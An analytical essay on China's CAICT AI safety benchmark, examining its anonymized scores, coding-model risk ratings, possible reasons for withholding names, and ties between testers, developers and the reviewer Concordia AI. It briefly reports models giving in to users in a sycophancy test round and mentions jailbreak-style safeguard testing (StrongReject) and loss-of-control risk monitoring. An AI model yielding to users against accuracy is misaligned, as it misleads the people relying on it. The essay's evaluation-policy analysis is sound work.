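CAICT also did not publicly attribute scores to companies in the last round of 2024, Ding noted in *ChinAI #315*, although he could name one participant, DeepSeek-VL-Chat. For the November 2026 sycophancy round, TMTPost reports an average, a maximum and the number of models in several score ranges. A customer could learn that some of the 26 models gave in to users less than 5 percent of the time and at least one did so more than 25 percent of the time, but not which models these were. Outsiders also cannot track an anonymous model from one round to the next.

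The missing grading rules matter as much as the missing names. If graders counted half of the invented model's 20 refusals as appropriate answers because it had explained why it was refusing, its Responsibility Score would rise from 70 to 80 while its Safety Score stayed at 90. Chance in the selection of questions matters much less, since a score of 90 percent on 7,343 randomly chosen questions has a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points.

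Reviewers have mentioned the anonymity of test results more than they have debated it. In *ChinAI #351*, Ding called CAICT's tests "very intriguing" but added that most of the reported results were anonymized. Concordia AI noted in *AI Safety in China #26* that CAICT had historically published anonymized results, but did not comment on whether it should.

The omission matters more because Chinese developers publish so few safety results themselves. China Economic Review lists the nine companies in the SemiAnalysis count, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.AI). CAICT has tested models from all three, so it may hold some of the missing results.

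### What the coding-model ratings reveal

CAICT disclosed more than usual about the 15 coding models it rated in 2025, including which companies made them. *ChinAI #351* includes the two high-risk models' scores on individual tests, but neither it nor Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* names the two models.

At least five of Alibaba's nine Qwen models must have been rated medium or high risk, because only four of the 15 models tested got a better rating than medium risk. Readers can't draw a similar conclusion about the other companies. Zhipu's four models could have received all four of the better ratings, and DeepSeek's two could have been the two high-risk models or among the safest.

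Alibaba probably made at least one of the two high-risk models, but the probability is high mostly because Alibaba had so many models in the test. If CAICT had assigned the two high-risk ratings at random, there would have been an 86 percent chance of at least one going to one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

The ratings therefore support the claim that most of these 15 models had weak safeguards when CAICT tested them. They don't support a ranking of the three companies, and a software team can't use them to find out whether the model it has installed is one of the two. Outsiders could test all 15 models because they are open-source, but without CAICT's prompts and grading rules, they would be running a different test and wouldn't know why any of their results differed from CAICT's.

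### Possible reasons for anonymity

AIIA published "Ten Questions and Ten Answers on the AI Safety Benchmark" on 17 April 2024, a week after the first results. IAPS cites it when defining the two scores. No reviewer reports that it explains why the names are missing, and no other statement of CAICT's reasons has been found.

The most likely defence of withholding names is that companies would stop volunteering if a bad result could embarrass them. CAICT might then test only models whose makers expected to do well, and the public would learn nothing about the rest. Developers could also train their models on published questions and raise their scores without making the models safer. That is a good reason to keep the questions private, but it doesn't explain why CAICT withholds names.

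Like CAICT, the industry consortium MLCommons anonymizes scores in its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, which presents a trial safety test in Simplified Chinese. MLCommons says it does this because the test is still under development. CAICT could have given the same reason in April 2024. That reason is weaker after more than two years of testing and a second version, although each new subject is to some extent a new test.

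Anonymity could also hinder international cooperation. At the first meeting of TC260's AI safety group in March 2026, its chair, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab, suggested exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results (*AI Safety in China #26*). Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) report in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that several people at that summer's World AI Conference in Shanghai independently supported an international standard for safety evaluation on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency. A foreign institute could hardly accept a CAICT result without knowing which model it belonged to and how CAICT had graded it. CAICT could satisfy the institute by sharing those details in confidence, but everyone else would still lack them.

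### How companies come to be tested

According to *ChinAI #351*, companies register for the 2026 tests, and CAICT assesses their models or products, then issues certificates and publicises the results. No reviewer describes a legal duty to enter these tests. They are separate from the internet regulator's review before launch. For that review, a company supplies material including a safety report of more than 100 pages and a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms, according to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*.

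Several experts told IAPS that commercial incentives were an important reason companies took part in CAICT's evaluations, since they could use a score to show potential customers that their products were good. The experts were talking about the evaluations in general, which were an established service well before the benchmark. In 2021 alone, a CAICT laboratory tested 107 products and services from more than 60 companies. IAPS also cites a March 2024 headline announcing that Baidu's cloud business had earned the highest level in a CAICT assessment of knowledge management. Companies could use a safety certificate to promote their products in the same way.

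Attracting customers may be a more reliable motive for taking the test than concern about safety. Graylin and colleagues report that leading Chinese AI developers generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority of their own. These companies need another reason to take a voluntary test, and a certificate they can advertise is an obvious candidate.

A company with a good result can publicise it while a company with a bad one stays anonymous, so the public would mainly learn the names of companies that did well. CAICT also has some reason to avoid upsetting companies it wants to take part in the next round. No reviewer has shown that it softened a grade, and none says whether companies pay for the tests. CAICT's findings on coding models were unfavourable, but it didn't name the worst performers, so no single company had much to lose from them.

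CAICT could have tested Llama 2 and the 15 coding models without their developers' help, because anyone could download them. It is unclear whether CAICT asked the developers first. If it didn't, those tests would be better evidence of its independence than any certificate, because a company can't keep a poor model out of a test it hasn't agreed to.

### Who is testing whom

Critics of industry testing can have quite different arrangements in mind, and only some of them apply to CAICT.

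| Arrangement | Who does the grading | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| A company tests itself | The developer, or a firm it pays | Safety results that developers publish about their own models, and much of the preparation for the regulator's filing |
| An alliance tests its members | A body to which the developers belong | AIIA's share in the benchmark, which its safety committee created with CAICT |
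| A state-linked institute tests volunteers | The institute | CAICT's assessments and certificates |

"Self-assessment" is the right term only when a company tests itself, though it can still be fair if the company hires help. The vendors that ChinaTalk contacted asked for 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (roughly $2,000 to $11,000) to prepare a filing for a generative AI service, and one promised a full refund if the regulator rejected the filing. Such a vendor has a direct interest in approval. By contrast, nothing suggests that developers mark their own models' answers in CAICT's rounds.

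The word is also wrong for the safety commitments that AIIA's members signed, because these are promises rather than tests. "Self-regulation" would be a reasonable name for them and for a "self-discipline" pledge that AIIA drafted in 2019, in which companies agreed to help write industry standards.

It is more accurate to describe the benchmark as an alliance testing its own members, but still not very accurate. The committee may give members influence over what the benchmark counts as safe, though no reviewer has documented who wrote the questions. But CAICT leads the alliance, and AI Frontiers even calls AIIA "a part of CAICT", so the members don't control the tester the way a testing company's owners would.

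CAICT, which runs and grades the tests, is best described as a state-linked institute, but such an institute can still be close to the organisations it tests. Two of the eight models in the first round came from CAICT's partners. CAICT has a joint research centre with Shanghai AI Lab, which makes InternLM, and IAPS concluded that the centre seemed to be aimed at promoting large models, with little focus on safety. CAICT also published its Fangsheng platform with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which developed AquilaChat2.

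CAICT has also worked with private companies. *Chinese SafetyQA* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a separate benchmark of short factual questions about safety. Nine of its twelve authors worked for Alibaba and two for CAICT. They presented it at a conference in the summer of 2025, around the time that CAICT released its ratings of the coding models, most of which were Alibaba's. CAICT's partner in the joint test of DeepSeek's R1 was Ant Group, which has its own large-model team, so one developer was helping to test another's model.

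None of this proves bias. Testers need technical knowledge that developers have, and joint research is a normal way to get it. Alibaba also received at least five medium or high ratings despite its connection with CAICT. But anonymity prevents readers from checking for favouritism by comparing the scores of CAICT's partners with everyone else's.

### Concordia AI's ties to the testers

Concordia AI, which gave version 2.0 its most favorable review, has ties to both CAICT and AIIA. In *The State of AI Safety in China*, published in May 2024, it said it had been selected as deputy chief expert of AIIA's safety committee. In March 2024, about two weeks before the first benchmark results, Concordia AI and CAICT jointly called for examples of good practice in managing the risks of advanced AI. The subjects ranged from model evaluations and red-teaming to the protection of model weights, the files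 that contain a trained model.

In the 2024 report's conflict-of-interest statement, Concordia AI described itself as independent and "not affiliated to or funded by any government or political group". It disclosed consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, but said that none of this work was related to the report and that it believed its findings were objective. It did not name the companies, so readers can't tell whether any of them make models that CAICT tests. The statement also leaves out the committee role, which appears on the previous slide.

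It is unclear whether Concordia AI still holds that role, as neither a renewal nor an end to it was known by early December 2026. *AI Safety in China #26* discusses AIIA's work and the new version of the benchmark without mentioning the role. If Concordia AI still held it, a favourable review should have disclosed that.

Despite this tie, Concordia AI has criticized the narrow 2025 results and the lack of weapons risks. A reader might reasonably trust its factual account of the benchmark but give its general praise somewhat less weight than praise from a reviewer with no connection to the committee.

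Concordia AI discloses more about its own tests than CAICT does. At its launch in 2025, Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform covered 15 developers and four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. It reported findings for named model families. For example, GPT and Claude models had low risk scores throughout, while biological risk rose steeply in Tencent's Hunyuan family. For DeepSeek and Qwen, risk scores for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical misuse rose early and then fell.

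It also named the tests it used, including CyBench, a set of hacking challenges, and StrongReject, which tries 31 ways of getting past a model's safeguards. Another laboratory could run those tests on the same models and compare results. Because the tests are public, their questions may have appeared in the models' training data. CAICT's private question bank should reduce that problem.

At the launch, Concordia AI complained that developers' assessments of their own models "lack standardization and independent verification". CAICT does reasonably well on standardization, since it gives a group of models the same test in each round, but it does badly on verification. Concordia AI publicly named Chinese models with rising risks and still launched the second version of its platform months later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, so naming models is evidently possible in China.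 CAICT could reply that this is easier for an organisation that doesn't need companies to register.
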